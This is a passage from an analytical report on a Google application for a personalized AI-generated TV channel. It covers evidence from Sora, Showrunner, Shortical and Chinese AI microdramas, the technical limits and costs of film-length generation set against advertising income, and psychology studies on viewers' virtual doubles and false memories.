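These controls protected people who had signed up but did much less for everyone else. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures soon filled the app despite OpenAI's rules. My Channel would leave the cricketer in the application's example equally unprotected.

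Sora reached number one in Apple's App Store in October 2025 but had left the top 100 by January, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November. They fell 32% in December and another 45% in January, to 1.2 million, according to estimates from the app-data firm Appfigures cited in ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success*. The December fall came despite the holidays, which usually bring a surge in downloads.

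Downloads measure only new users, though, so they can fall while existing users stay. Sora averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to data from Sensor Tower, another app-data firm, in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). Fudan University reproduces Sensor Tower's count of more than 8 million downloads in the last quarter of 2025. Adding the Appfigures estimates for January and February brings the total to a little over 10 million, so Sora's users in March equaled somewhat less than half its downloads by the end of February.

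This is only a rough guide to retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. It mixes two firms' estimates, and some of March's users had only just joined. Others may have returned to save their videos after OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March. The share of early users who stayed was probably lower, but people were still using Sora when it closed.

Users spent very little money in the app. In-app purchases peaked at $540,000 in December and fell to $367,000 in January. Sacra estimates that the app had about 5 million monthly users, so January's purchases came to roughly 7 cents per user. OpenAI had to pay for every clip they generated.

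OpenAI closed Sora to narrow its focus and free up computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) gives a different reason, that Sora was too addictive, but the article's summary attributes the closure to computing costs. The addictive app in the article is TikTok, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been studying for Sora. Sora's downloads had fallen by two-thirds in three months, so it doesn't appear to have been addictive.

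Sora's closure is therefore mixed evidence about My Channel. It suggests that putting yourself in a clip loses some of its appeal within months and few people will pay for it. But OpenAI also had more profitable uses for its chips. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as a bid for attention and possibly advertising money. Google is already very good at selling ads around video.

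The closure also ended Disney's plan to show Sora videos on its streaming service, Disney+, and to invest up to $1 billion in OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Disney+ would have been a better test because its viewing figures would have shown whether people choose AI clips when professional films are available on the same service.

OpenAI shut down the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, three days before Google announced video generation on televisions. OpenAI said it would end other companies' access to the model on 24 September. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, it also promised to permanently delete users' data after any final chance to export it.

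*OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, published in The Information in October 2026, reported that Sora might return. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research. The start-up would sell tools to film and television producers, so the plan would not bring back the app in which ordinary people starred.

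### Showrunner

Fable's Showrunner is closer to television than Sora was. It opened to the public at the end of July 2025 with two animated comedies, *Exit Valley* and *Everything Is Fine*. Users could write prompts for new scenes or whole episodes, and put themselves and their friends into the story. In GamesBeat's *Amazon invests in Fable's Showrunner 'Netflix of AI' interactive streaming platform*, Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, imagined people at home describing a show and starting to watch it within a minute or two.

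Animation makes it much easier to cast the viewer as the star, because a cartoon version of someone has to be recognizable but doesn't have to pass for the real person. My Channel could also use animation, although reporters covering the application mostly assume realistic doubles.

Saatchi told ITC.ua it was a surprise that users wanted to tell stories about themselves, because Fable hadn't designed the service for that. This is slightly better evidence than a founder's praise for a planned feature, but it is still an anecdote, without figures, from someone selling the product.

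Showrunner's closed trial had 10,000 users, according to Particle.news' *Fable's Showrunner Debuts Free AI Streaming Service Backed by Amazon*. News reports credited Showrunner with 80 million views, but those were for AI episodes based on *South Park* that Fable had released earlier. Those episodes starred famous characters, and the people watching had not made them.

The service was free at launch, and Fable planned to charge people who made episodes $10 to $20 a month for credits. Its later history is much less well documented than Sora's, so it is hard to tell whether users kept making episodes after trying it.

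Smaller apps advertise much the same thing. According to its store listing, *PopShort.AI* lets users upload a character, become the lead of a short drama and choose what happens next. The listing shows that the developer expected the idea to attract downloads but, like a patent application, it shows little else.

### Shortical and the market for faces

Shortical, a company in Tel Aviv, makes microdramas, which are serials for phones told in vertical episodes of one to three minutes. It started in January 2025 with live actors and released its first AI series, *Bound by Fire*, in May 2026. Roettgers reports in *For better or worse, AI microdramas are here* that the series helped the company raise $100 million in July, even though a child in it changes height between shots.

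Shortical also invites the public to license their faces. Applicants send a link to a social media account, and the company decides from the profile picture whether the face might suit a future character. If a role comes up, it sends a contract covering any further checks, the production, the part and the payment, according to 林 (2026), in *Aki Avni授權AI分身演短劇，真人如何參與製作？*.

Shortical's best-known licensed double is an AI version of the Israeli actor Aki Avni. With his approval and creative involvement, it stars in *Inevitable*, which opened on 13 November 2026. He plays an actor who sells his likeness to an AI studio and finds his double implicated in an attempted murder (Patton, 2026, *Shortical's AI-Generated 'Inevitable' Premieres With Approved AI Double From Aki Avni*).

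A contract for a named role gives people more control than a general permission in an app's settings, but it would be hard to apply to My Channel, which might create several roles a night for the same person. Shortical also shows one person's face to many strangers, while My Channel would show a user's face mainly to that user.

Shortical has more than a million viewers a month, perhaps a fifth of whom pay, and its revenue could approach $100 million a year, according to *Shortical's AI-based short films could become a $100M business* (Takahashi, 2026). If 200,000 people provide all that revenue, each pays about $500 a year, which is a lot for a phone app. Alternatively, subscribers may come and go quickly, so that many more than 200,000 pay at some point in the year. The figures therefore don't show whether people keep watching.

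The amount of viewing is also modest. F4 Fund, an investment firm, reports Shortical's claim that people in the US watch more than 20 million episodes of its shows a month, including its live-action series. If that audience is about a million people, the average viewer watches around 20 episodes a month, which takes between 20 minutes and an hour. My Channel would need to hold someone's attention for that long in one evening.

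In China, a market has developed for the use of ordinary people's faces in AI dramas. People upload photographs, verify their identity, set a price and specify what kinds of content they will appear in, as Li (2026) explains in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*. A person might earn about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video. 澎湃新闻's *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026) found advertisements offering 150 yuan to use a face for a year and 500 yuan for lifetime use.

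Producers want these faces partly because AI-invented ones look alike. Viewers complained so often that Hongguo, a microdrama platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, told creators to stop using near-identical characters (Lu, 2026, *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem*). A channel that cast its viewer in everything would have a similar problem, because every programme would have the same lead.

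### AI dramas without the viewer in them

China also provides the best evidence that people will watch generated drama at all. Chinese companies released about 128,000 microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, about 122,000 of them made with AI, according to industry figures in the 澎湃新闻 article. *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI microdramas a day, on average, in the first half of the year. If the two counts use the same definition, output rose from roughly 1,360 a day in the first quarter to about 1,800 in the second.

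These sources may define AI dramas differently. The same article describes dramas in which AI generates the actors, voices and scenes, while Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* describes the 95% share more loosely, as microdramas that used AI somewhere in production. The figures also measure supply, not viewership. A company can release a thousand cheap series in the hope that a few succeed, so most may have hardly any viewers.

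Some AI shows clearly have plenty of viewers. Each of the first three episodes of *The Inverse Zone*, a monster mystery made by a team of three, received more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, according to Li and Li (2026) in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry*. An actor named Oksana, who lost most of her work to AI microdramas, still calls them "truly good" and falls asleep listening to them. Her opinion is little evidence of what the average viewer thinks, but she has more reason than most to dislike them.

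Outside China, most of the figures come from the companies. Holywater, a Ukrainian platform, told a conference that retention for its AI series was similar to that for live action. DashReels, an Indian app, reported 10 million monthly users, a million daily users and 68% retention on AI content, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real*. The retention figure is hard to interpret without a time period, because keeping 68% of users for a day is much easier than keeping them for a month. A million daily users out of 10 million monthly users would mean that the average user opens the app about three days a month.

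People also do much of the work on these series. Dashverse, the company behind DashReels, employs 700 people across its platform and uses human writers for every script. It spends ten days to a month on scripting and another month on production. Its audience has accepted AI visuals for stories that professionals wrote and checked. In My Channel, a model would also write the story, and the viewer would be the first person to watch the result.

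### Making a show that nobody requested

The table compares these services with My Channel. The biggest difference is in who starts the video.

| Service | Who starts the video | Whose face appears | What shapes the video | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Channel, as described | The system | The viewer's, as an option | Viewing history, profile, time and place | Advertisers, at least in part |
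| Google TV clips | The viewer | Anyone in a photo the viewer supplies | A spoken request and any photo | No charge mentioned at launch |
| YouTube custom feed | Creators, before the viewer asks | The creators' or their actors' | The creators' choices; a prompt only selects videos | Mostly advertisers |
| Google Vids avatar | The user | The user's | A selfie, a voice recording and a script | Google; free to users |
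| Sora, until April 2026 | The user | The user's, or a consenting friend's | A prompt and a face scan | Mostly OpenAI, with some in-app purchases |
| Showrunner | The user | A cartoon version of the user | A prompt and an existing series | Free at launch, with a monthly charge planned for people making episodes |
| Shortical | The company | An invented or licensed actor's | Writers, and data on the whole audience | Subscribers |

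None of these services uses a person's viewing record to make them a programme without being asked. Google comes closest, because the same television can recommend videos based on data about the viewer and generate new ones on request. Connecting the two would take a fairly small software change, but it would greatly change what the viewer does, since they would no longer have to ask for a video.

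A request shows that somebody wants the video, and usually what would count as a success. It also makes the viewer partly the author. Much of the fun of making a video of a grandfather on the moon is in having thought of it, and people who made Sora clips could show them to friends. My Channel would remove the effort of writing a prompt, but it might also remove some of the enjoyment. But most people who watch television don't want to write anything, so a service that requires prompts will never reach them.

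The published usage figures don't show which effect would be larger. A person who opens an app once to make a ten-second clip counts as a monthly user, just like a person who watches it every night. New apps also attract many people who are only curious, and companies choose which numbers to release. Sora's figures are more useful than most because outside firms estimated them and continued to do so as the app declined.

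A better test would offer generated programmes to ordinary viewers alongside the shows they already watch, without asking them for a prompt. After two or three months, when the novelty had worn off, Google could count how many of the generated programmes people finished. It could also star the viewer in a random half of them to find out whether that makes people watch longer. Google already has the televisions, viewing records and video model needed for this trial.

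## Technical tests and costs of film-length personal video

Google would need whole programmes to run that trial, but its newest video model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes at most 15 seconds of video at a time. The model came out on 5 November 2026 and belongs to a newer family than Veo. It takes text, images and video as input and produces video with matching sound. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, lists the main improvements as longer clips, stronger consistency and a 30% lower price.

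To make a personal film, a system needs a video model, and it also has to plan a long story, keep the viewer's face the same from shot to shot, copy the viewer's voice, and choose a plot the viewer will like. The tools of late 2026 can attempt all of this, and voice copying is probably the closest to solved. Cost is a bigger obstacle than any of the technical problems.

### A story longer than one clip

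Most shots in a film last only a few seconds, so a 15-second limit is less restrictive than it sounds. A 90-minute film would need 360 clips at the maximum length, or more than 1,000 at the pace of normal editing. The main difficulty is keeping those clips consistent with one another.

A language model usually plans the video. It writes an outline, divides it into scenes and then shots, and writes a prompt for each shot. A feature-length screenplay is roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments). The newest Gemini language models can handle more than a million, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Such a model can therefore use the whole script when it writes the prompt for the final shot.

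The video model has a much shorter memory. When it continues a scene, Omni 1.1, the previous version, can use up to 10 seconds of existing footage, while earlier models used only the last second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. If John, the viewer in the application's sample screen, loses his hat in the opening scene, the video model has no record of that an hour later, so the planner has to mention his bare head in the prompt or supply a picture of it. The planner has to do the same for every injury, change of clothes and broken window.

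Google also limits how long a shot can continue. Omni 1.1 users could extend a video in 10-second steps to a total of 40 seconds. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory listing based on Google's documentation, gives a limit of 30 seconds for version 1.2. Either limit would cover nearly any shot in an ordinary thriller. Once a video reaches the limit, the system has to cut and start a new clip, with only the prompt and some pictures to connect it to the last one.

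Researchers have also tried to give the video model itself a longer memory. In April 2025, a month before Google filed its application, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues published *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*. They added layers to an existing model. These layers store what has happened so far in a small neural network that keeps learning as the video goes on. They trained the model on *Tom and Jerry* cartoons and gave it written storyboards for one-minute stories.

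People compared 100 videos per method, and the new method finished 34 points ahead on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which means people would prefer it to its rival about 55% of the time. The videos still had visible faults. This evidence is old as a guide to what models can do now, but it is useful for judging the application because one coherent minute of a familiar cartoon was still a research result when Google described a channel of films and episodes.

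### The viewer's face

Supplying pictures of the viewer with each prompt is called conditioning on reference images. Omni 1.2 accepts up to six reference images, according to TrustList, but only two when it edits or extends an existing video, according to Google Cloud. Two images would cover John and one other character, leaving none for the room they are in.

*Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) quotes Google as promising that its new model will show "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions" and keep characters consistent from shot to shot. Google gives no score to support the promise. TrustList looked for an independent test of the model and found none.

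*OpenS2V-Nexus* (Yuan et al., 2025) includes an academic benchmark for this task, with 180 prompts in seven categories, each with reference pictures of the people or things to include. Software scores each clip separately for how well it preserves the subject, how natural it looks and how closely it follows the prompt. The separate scores matter because a model can get the face right by copying the photograph's pose and lighting, which looks wrong if the person is supposed to be running down a dark street. The paper reports this fault in the models of the time. It also reports that models preserved people less faithfully than animals and objects, and could do worse on kinds of people who were scarce in their training data.

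Those models are more than a year old, and Omni 1.2 is probably much better. But even with newer models, the test only scores short, separate clips made from reference pictures that the researchers chose. My Channel would have to make hundreds of clips in a row from whatever photos John has, some of which may be blurred.

Even a low error rate per clip makes an error likely somewhere in a film. If each of 360 clips has a 99% chance of showing John correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of a film with no errors is 0.99^360, or about 3%. A 10-minute episode of 40 clips has a 67% chance of having no errors. For a 50% chance of an error-free film, the model could fail only about once in 520 clips.

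A working system would check each clip and replace the bad ones, so checking matters as much as generating. If one attempt in four is good enough, and an automatic checker accepts every good clip but also 5% of the bad ones, about 13% of the accepted clips would still be bad, or 47 in the film. A human editor would catch most of those but would cost too much for a film with one viewer.

The acceptable number of errors depends on the genre. A face that changes slightly during the film is a nuisance in a romantic comedy but might pass unnoticed in an animated one. John may also reject images of his own face that any face-recognition program would accept, though a slightly wrong nose on a friend would probably bother him less.

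### The viewer's voice

A speech model copies a voice using a set of numbers that describe how the person sounds in a recorded sample. The sample can be short, and the person doesn't need to have said any of the words in the script.

In 2025, listeners had difficulty telling AI voice clones from real voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played people recordings of real speakers and AI copies of them. Listeners judged a copy and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI voice as artificial about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

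This is the strongest result for any of the four tasks, but it comes from short recordings of ordinary speech by people the listeners didn't know. A leading role also requires shouting, whispering and crying. Developers can mark such effects in the script with Google's latest speech models, which became generally available in October 2026 and support dialogue between several speakers. According to Google Cloud's notes, copying a particular person's voice was still a preview feature in these models.

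The quality of a voice clone also depends on the source of the sample. Users of Google's avatar feature record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. That gives the system clean sound and a willing speaker. The stored television commands in the application would be worse material, since people tend to say them in a flat voice from across the room, sometimes over the programme they want to change. A clone made from them might imitate John well when he makes a routine request but poorly in an emotional scene.

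John may also dislike an accurate copy of his voice. People hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds strange to them.

Google has been more careful with voices than with pictures. It withheld speech editing when it launched the first Omni model in May, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). According to The Next Web's headline, Google held back the avatar mode, but eWeek describes it as part of the launch. The disagreement matters less now that Google Vids offers free avatars with the user's voice.

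### A plot to suit the viewer

The last task is the cheapest to attempt, but its results are the hardest to judge. A language model can read a list of what John has watched, summarise his tastes in a paragraph, and write a plot to match. At Google's August 2026 prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 30,000 tokens of output cost about 23 cents. The system could write ten complete scripts of that length for John and choose the best for less than $3, or somewhat more if the model reasons at length before it writes.

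Choosing the best is difficult because the viewing record contains what John watched and perhaps where he stopped, but not why he liked it. If he finished a heist series, he may have enjoyed the planning scenes, the lead actor, or watching it with his sister. A recommendation system can be wrong about the reason and still suggest a good programme, because professionals made it and other people have already enjoyed it. But a system writing from scratch has to identify what John liked and then write it well.

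Video benchmarks such as the one by Yuan and colleagues can't measure this because they compare a clip with its prompt and don't involve a viewer. In a fair test, the same model would film two plots, one written from John's record and one from a stranger's, and John would watch them without knowing which was which. If he is no more likely to finish his own, the viewing data adds nothing. Comparing a personal film with no film, or with a badly made general one, wouldn't separate the effect of personal data from the effect of a decent script.

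Google could run the first stage of this test very cheaply by asking people to choose between written outlines. The results would be weak evidence of whether the finished film is any good, but they could rule out the idea before anybody paid for the video.

### What a film would cost

Google charges for Omni video by the token and counts 5,792 tokens for each second at 720p, which is below full high definition. At $12 per million tokens, a second costs about 7 cents. TrustList lists prices of 2.3 cents a second at 360p, which looks soft on a large television, 10.4 cents at 1080p and 20.9 cents at 4K. For the two highest resolutions, software enlarges a smaller picture and fills in the detail.

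The cost of generating a film is its length in seconds multiplied by the price per second and by the number of takes (attempts at a clip) generated for each one kept.

The number of takes is the least certain part of the cost estimate. Google says creators already generate several videos before getting the right one. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to video models, estimates that matching a character across two shots often takes three to five attempts per shot. It also suggests multiplying a simple cost estimate by 1.5 to 2 to allow for retakes in general. Both figures are for the first Omni model, and WaveSpeedAI cites no tests to support them. In the same article, it guessed that Google would charge between 20 and 60 cents a second, but the actual price was about 10 cents. Two takes is therefore a reasonable middle assumption for the new model, and four is a pessimistic one.

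| Version | 10-minute episode (600 seconds) | 90-minute film (5,400 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 360p, one take | $14 | $124 |
| 720p, one take | $42 | $378 |
| 720p, two takes | $84 | $756 |
| 720p, four takes | $168 | $1,512 |
| 1080p, one take | $62 | $562 |
| 4K, one take | $125 | $1,129 |

These sums of a few hundred dollars are tiny by film-making standards, but each covers one film for one person, and a channel would have to keep making them. An hour of 720p video every night, at two takes, would cost about $15,000 a month. If the system made all four of the films on John's sample screen in advance, it would spend more than $3,000, even if he watched only one.

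Low-resolution drafts can reduce the cost. A 360p draft costs a third as much as a 720p clip, so the system could make three drafts of each shot, pick one and remake it at 720p. That would cost about $750 for the film, compared with $1,134 for three full takes. But video models don't reliably produce the same clip at a different resolution, so the remade shot might not match the draft. Omni 1.2 can avoid that problem by enlarging the chosen draft instead.

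The script and voice add little to the total cost. In August, Google charged $20 per million audio tokens for its Gemini 3.1 speech model. At 25 tokens per second of audio, 90 minutes of uninterrupted speech would cost $2.70.

These are the prices Google charges other companies. Its own costs are presumably lower, because it designs its own AI chips and doesn't have to pay itself a profit margin. Computing can also be cheaper when the work isn't urgent. Google gives a 50% discount on many of its language models for work that can wait up to a day. The discount doesn't cover Omni, but a personal film could also be made a day before it is watched.

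### What the advertisements would bring in

Advertising income per viewer-hour is the number of ads shown multiplied by the price per thousand views, divided by 1,000. Suppose My Channel shows 12 half-minute ads an hour and advertisers pay $25 per thousand views, a plausible price for streaming television in the United States. The channel earns 30 cents an hour from each viewer. A 90-minute film with 18 ads earns 45 cents and costs $756 at two takes, or 1,680 times what it earns.

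The next table shows how far each assumption would have to move, by itself, for the film to break even.

| Assumption | Value used | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Price of generating an hour of 720p video | $252 | $0.15 |
| Price per thousand ad views | $25 | $42,000 |
| Ads in the film | 18 | 30,240 |
| People who watch the same film | 1 | 1,680 |

The third row would require more than ten days of advertisements. No plausible change in the advertising market would close a gap this large, even if Google's knowledge of the viewer let it charge several times the normal rate.

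Advertising would not cover the cost of a film even under several favourable assumptions. If the film were 360p, every first take were usable, and Google's real cost were a tenth of the list price, the film would cost about $12. Even if advertising rose to 16 ads an hour at $50 per thousand views, the film would earn $1.20, about a tenth of its cost.

The remaining option is cheaper generation, and prices are falling. The first Omni model cost about 10 cents a second in Google's August price list, and the November model costs 7 cents. If the price fell by 30% every six months, the film would break even in a little over ten years. Prices for some language models have fallen about tenfold in a year, and at that pace it would take a little over three years. These forecasts are uncertain because a developer can use a price cut to make better-looking video instead of cheaper video. But a patent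 can last 20 years from filing, so the application can make sense even if the film wouldn't break even today.

Subscriptions would come closer than ads to covering the cost, but would still fall far short. A $20 monthly subscription would pay for just under five minutes of 720p video a month, with no retakes. By the rough estimate given earlier, a paying Shortical viewer may be worth $500 a year, which would pay for about two hours.

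### Sharing the cost between viewers

A conventional film's cost is spread across its audience. If a studio spends $50 million and 100 million people watch, the film costs 50 cents per viewer. Each additional viewer adds almost nothing to the cost, so the studio gains from every one. A personalized film is made for one viewer. That person's friends might watch it once for fun, but the system would make each of them a separate film at full cost.

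Making episodes shorter doesn't improve the ratio of cost to revenue. A 10-minute episode at two takes costs $84 and carries two ads, which earn 5 cents, so it also costs 1,680 times what it earns. Short episodes do waste less when someone stops watching, and they are technically much easier to make. A channel could also show a short personal episode among ordinary videos and use their revenue to cover its cost.

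Reusing scenes across viewers helps more. The cost per viewer is the shared cost divided by the number of viewers, plus the cost of whatever is made for that viewer alone. If thousands of people received the same 90-minute thriller with 5% of it personalized, those 270 seconds would cost $38 per viewer at two takes, still about 84 times the advertising income. The film's ads would pay for roughly three seconds of personal video at two takes, or six if the first take is always good, which is enough for a glimpse of the viewer in a crowd, as in the application's cricket example.

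Personalizing films by taste would cost much less per viewer than personalizing them by face, because people with the same tastes can share a film. The nurse in Manchester is unlikely to be the only person who likes both baking contests and detective stories. If 1,680 people like that combination and all watch to the end, advertising would cover the cost of a baking mystery made for the whole group. Google could make thousands of such films for small audiences at today's prices. Viewers would no longer star in them, but Google could use the three fields in the sample prompt to tailor a film to a group almost as easily as to one person.

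Replacing faces is the cheapest way to keep the viewer in the lead role. Google would make one thriller with an invented hero and change only the hero's face for each viewer. Using Omni for the edits would save little. If the hero's face is on screen for 30 minutes, editing that footage at 7 cents a second would cost $126 per viewer. Specialised face-swapping programs need far less computing because they alter only a small part of each frame. If one ran at normal playback speed on a chip that cost 50 cents an hour, those 30 minutes would cost 25 cents, which the film's 45 cents of advertising revenue would cover.

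The margin is thin, and generating the viewer's voice would eliminate it. Twenty minutes of the hero's dialogue would cost 60 cents at Google's August list price for speech, more than the ads bring in. Face replacement also keeps the original hero's height, build and walk, so it suits some viewers better than others. John would star in the same thriller as thousands of other people, and his character would have the original hero's voice unless Google paid extra to replace it.

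## Experiments and surveys on viewers

Replacing the hero's face would cost more than half of a film's advertising revenue, so Google would want to know whether people watch more when they see themselves. Psychologists have been showing people their own doubles since the 2000s, but have mostly measured exercise, memory and attitudes to brands. Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in advertising. None of this research involves people watching television for an evening, but some of it is useful for judging My Channel.

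### Exercise after watching a virtual self

The most fully reported experiments are about exercise. *Virtual Self-Modeling* (Fox and Bailenson, 2009) describes three, mostly on students aged about 20. The researchers photographed each participant, made a 3D model of the head, and attached it to a standard body to create a double. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the double from the outside, much as they would see a character in a film.

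In one experiment, 63 students lifted light weights and could then stop or carry on. Those who saw their double grow thinner as they exercised and fatter as they rested did an average of 16 extra repetitions, compared with 1.7 for students whose double never changed and 0.6 for students who saw an empty room. The treatment accounted for about 27% of the variation in repetitions (a partial eta squared of 0.27), a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

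The difference between 1.7 and 0.6 was not statistically significant, which matters more for My Channel than the main result does. Seeing a double of themselves had no clear effect on the students unless something they cared about happened to it. Likewise, putting John in a dull thriller may not make it more interesting.

Fox and Bailenson asked 53 people to march on the spot while they watched a figure lose or gain weight. The figure had either the participant's own face or a stranger's. People who saw their own face did 62 voluntary repetitions on average, and people who saw a stranger's did 28, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Rewarding exercise with weight loss worked about as well as punishing inactivity with weight gain.

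In the remaining experiment, 73 students watched a figure for just over five minutes while memorizing numbers that flashed on its chest. The next day, those who had seen themselves running reported an average of 142 minutes of exercise since the session, compared with 67 minutes for those who had seen a stranger running and 62 for those who had seen themselves standing around. The groups didn't differ in everyday activity such as walking and climbing stairs.

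No participant guessed the purpose of that experiment, so they probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the exercise times were self-reported, and they varied so much among those who saw themselves running (a standard deviation of 146 minutes) that a few very active people could have raised that group's average considerably. The experiments are good evidence that a person's own double can affect behaviour more than a stranger's, but they don't show reliably how large the difference is.

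The doubles didn't look much like the participants, who rated the likeness at about 2.7 out of 5, compared with about 1.9 for the strangers. A modern video model would produce a much closer likeness, which could make the effect stronger or change it altogether. In their 2021 editorial *The Social Impact of Deepfakes*, Hancock and Bailenson call the older doubles "relatively cartoonish" and expect new psychological effects from video that looks real. They also describe an experiment by Weisman and Peña in which people trusted AI less after seeing a talking head with their own face. The software made the eyes look strange, and the resulting eeriness partly explained the loss of trust. If My Channel made a small mistake in John's face, he might like the film less than if it had starred a stranger.

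In *Physiological responses to virtual selves and virtual others*, Fox, Bailenson and Ricciardi measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. It was highest when participants saw themselves running or a stranger standing around. The first result fits the exercise experiments, but the second is hard to explain, and with only ten participants neither is reliable.

The exercise results would carry over best to ordinary habits. John can't defuse a bomb as his character does in an action thriller, but he could copy what the character eats, drinks or smokes. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, though. *Doppelgangers* (Bailenson, 2012) reports that men ate more sweets after watching their doubles eat them, while women ate fewer.

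Repetition may also weaken the effect. Researchers have since tried AI-generated avatars of people exercising. Participants found them motivating at first, then grew used to the repetition, and only gradually came to see the avatar as a goal. Audio versions had little or no measurable effect on fitness. My Channel would change the story each time but keep the same lead, so viewers might get used to seeing themselves well before they tired of the stories.

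### Advertisements that feature the viewer

A person's own image also seems to make advertising more effective. *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2011) compared advertisements that showed the participant using a product with ones that showed a stranger. People liked the brand more, and said they were more likely to buy it, when they saw themselves in online advertisements. Photographs worked better than text. In virtual reality, people preferred the brand of clothing that their own double wore.

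Bailenson describes simple pictures in which the researchers pasted participants' heads onto people in billboards, such as someone holding a soft drink from an invented brand. Participants remembered the brand better and preferred it, even though the trick was obvious. This is the best evidence that a double can influence people who know it is fake, as My Channel's viewers would know.

However, the brands were invented, so participants had no earlier opinion of them. Such a picture may do less to change people's opinions of a car or phone they have already used. Participants also only said what they would buy, and such statements often overestimate actual purchases.

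The effect also depends on the details of the advertisement. *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* reports that, in an experiment with 63 people and unfamiliar brands, showing the person's name with their picture improved attitudes more than showing the picture alone. *Putting the Me in Endorsement* describes a related experiment in which people received brand recommendations from a digital assistant they believed was tailored to them. The benefit depended on whether they identified with the assistant and felt that they were interacting with it. Ahn and Bailenson also found that interactivity contributed to their results. Someone watching a show has little to interact with, so My Channel might lose some of the benefit.

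These experiments would apply most directly if Google put John in the advertisements, but nothing reported from the application describes that. Its stitcher could insert an ordinary car advertisement into a film starring John, and the experiments don't show that this would sell more cars. He might pay closer attention because he had been watching himself, or the interruption might annoy him more than usual.

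### False memories from edited pictures and doubles

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) tested whether AI-edited pictures can change what people remember. The researchers showed 200 US adults 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for another two, and then showed each of four groups a different second set of pictures. They then asked the participants about the original photographs, including 12 that had been edited for some groups, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing someone's expression.

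| What the group saw in the second set | Average false memories, out of 12 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs again | 2.3 | 19% |
| Five-second AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 | 24% |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 31% |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 4.6 | 39% |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, a difference of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. They were also more confident in those false memories. Turning an unedited photograph into a video produced a much smaller increase, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't list as statistically significant. The editing therefore seems to have increased false memories more than the animation did.

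The second set carried a label saying that AI had enhanced the images, but many people were still misled. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because there was no unlabelled group for comparison.

The experiment is large by the standards of this field, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to hunt for a favourable result afterward. But its findings apply poorly to most of what My Channel would show. Participants confused two nearly identical pictures seen minutes apart, and the pictures weren't of themselves. If John watches himself rob a casino, he has no memory of a real robbery to confuse it with.

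The application's cricket example is riskier because it puts the viewer into a real event. A fan who watched the World Cup at home and then saw a realistic scene of himself cheering in the stands could, years later, remember the match correctly but think he had been there. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016), in *It Must Be My Favorite Brand*, found something similar on a smaller scale. They photographed 50 people with baskets of their favourite brands, and a week later showed them copies of the photos with some of the brands replaced. People often misremembered choosing the substitutes and then came to like them more.

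Those participants had no reason to doubt the photograph, while a My Channel viewer would know the scene was generated. Hancock and Bailenson think most people discount a deepfake in a film because they know the film is fiction. They raise the possibility that it could still weaken a memory, but don't settle the question. Their example is the *Star Wars* films, in which a digital Carrie Fisher appeared after the actor's death.

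Children may find it harder to distinguish what they have done from what they have watched a double do. Kathryn Segovia, a graduate student in Bailenson's laboratory, studied 55 preschool and elementary-school children. Some put on a headset and watched a double of themselves do something they had never done, such as swimming with whales. Others watched another child's double, imagined the event, or did none of these. The researchers questioned the children before the session, just after it, and about five days later.

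Among the older children, both those who had seen themselves and those who had only imagined the event reported more false memories than those who had done neither. Preschool children formed false memories about equally often in every group. The 55 children were spread over four groups and two age ranges, so each comparison involved very few children. After a correction for unequal variation between the groups, the older children's result was significant immediately after the session (p = 0.03) but narrowly missed the usual threshold five days later (p = 0.06).

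Bailenson made the finding sound stronger in a later summary. He said that more than half of the older children who saw themselves believed they had really swum with whales, and he contrasted them with children who had seen someone else. The statistically clear difference was from children who had neither seen nor imagined anything. The study is still a good reason for caution about such films on a family television. The application gives the example of a user who watches children's films on Friday nights, and a seven-year-old who stars in one might watch it many times.

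### Polls on AI in advertising

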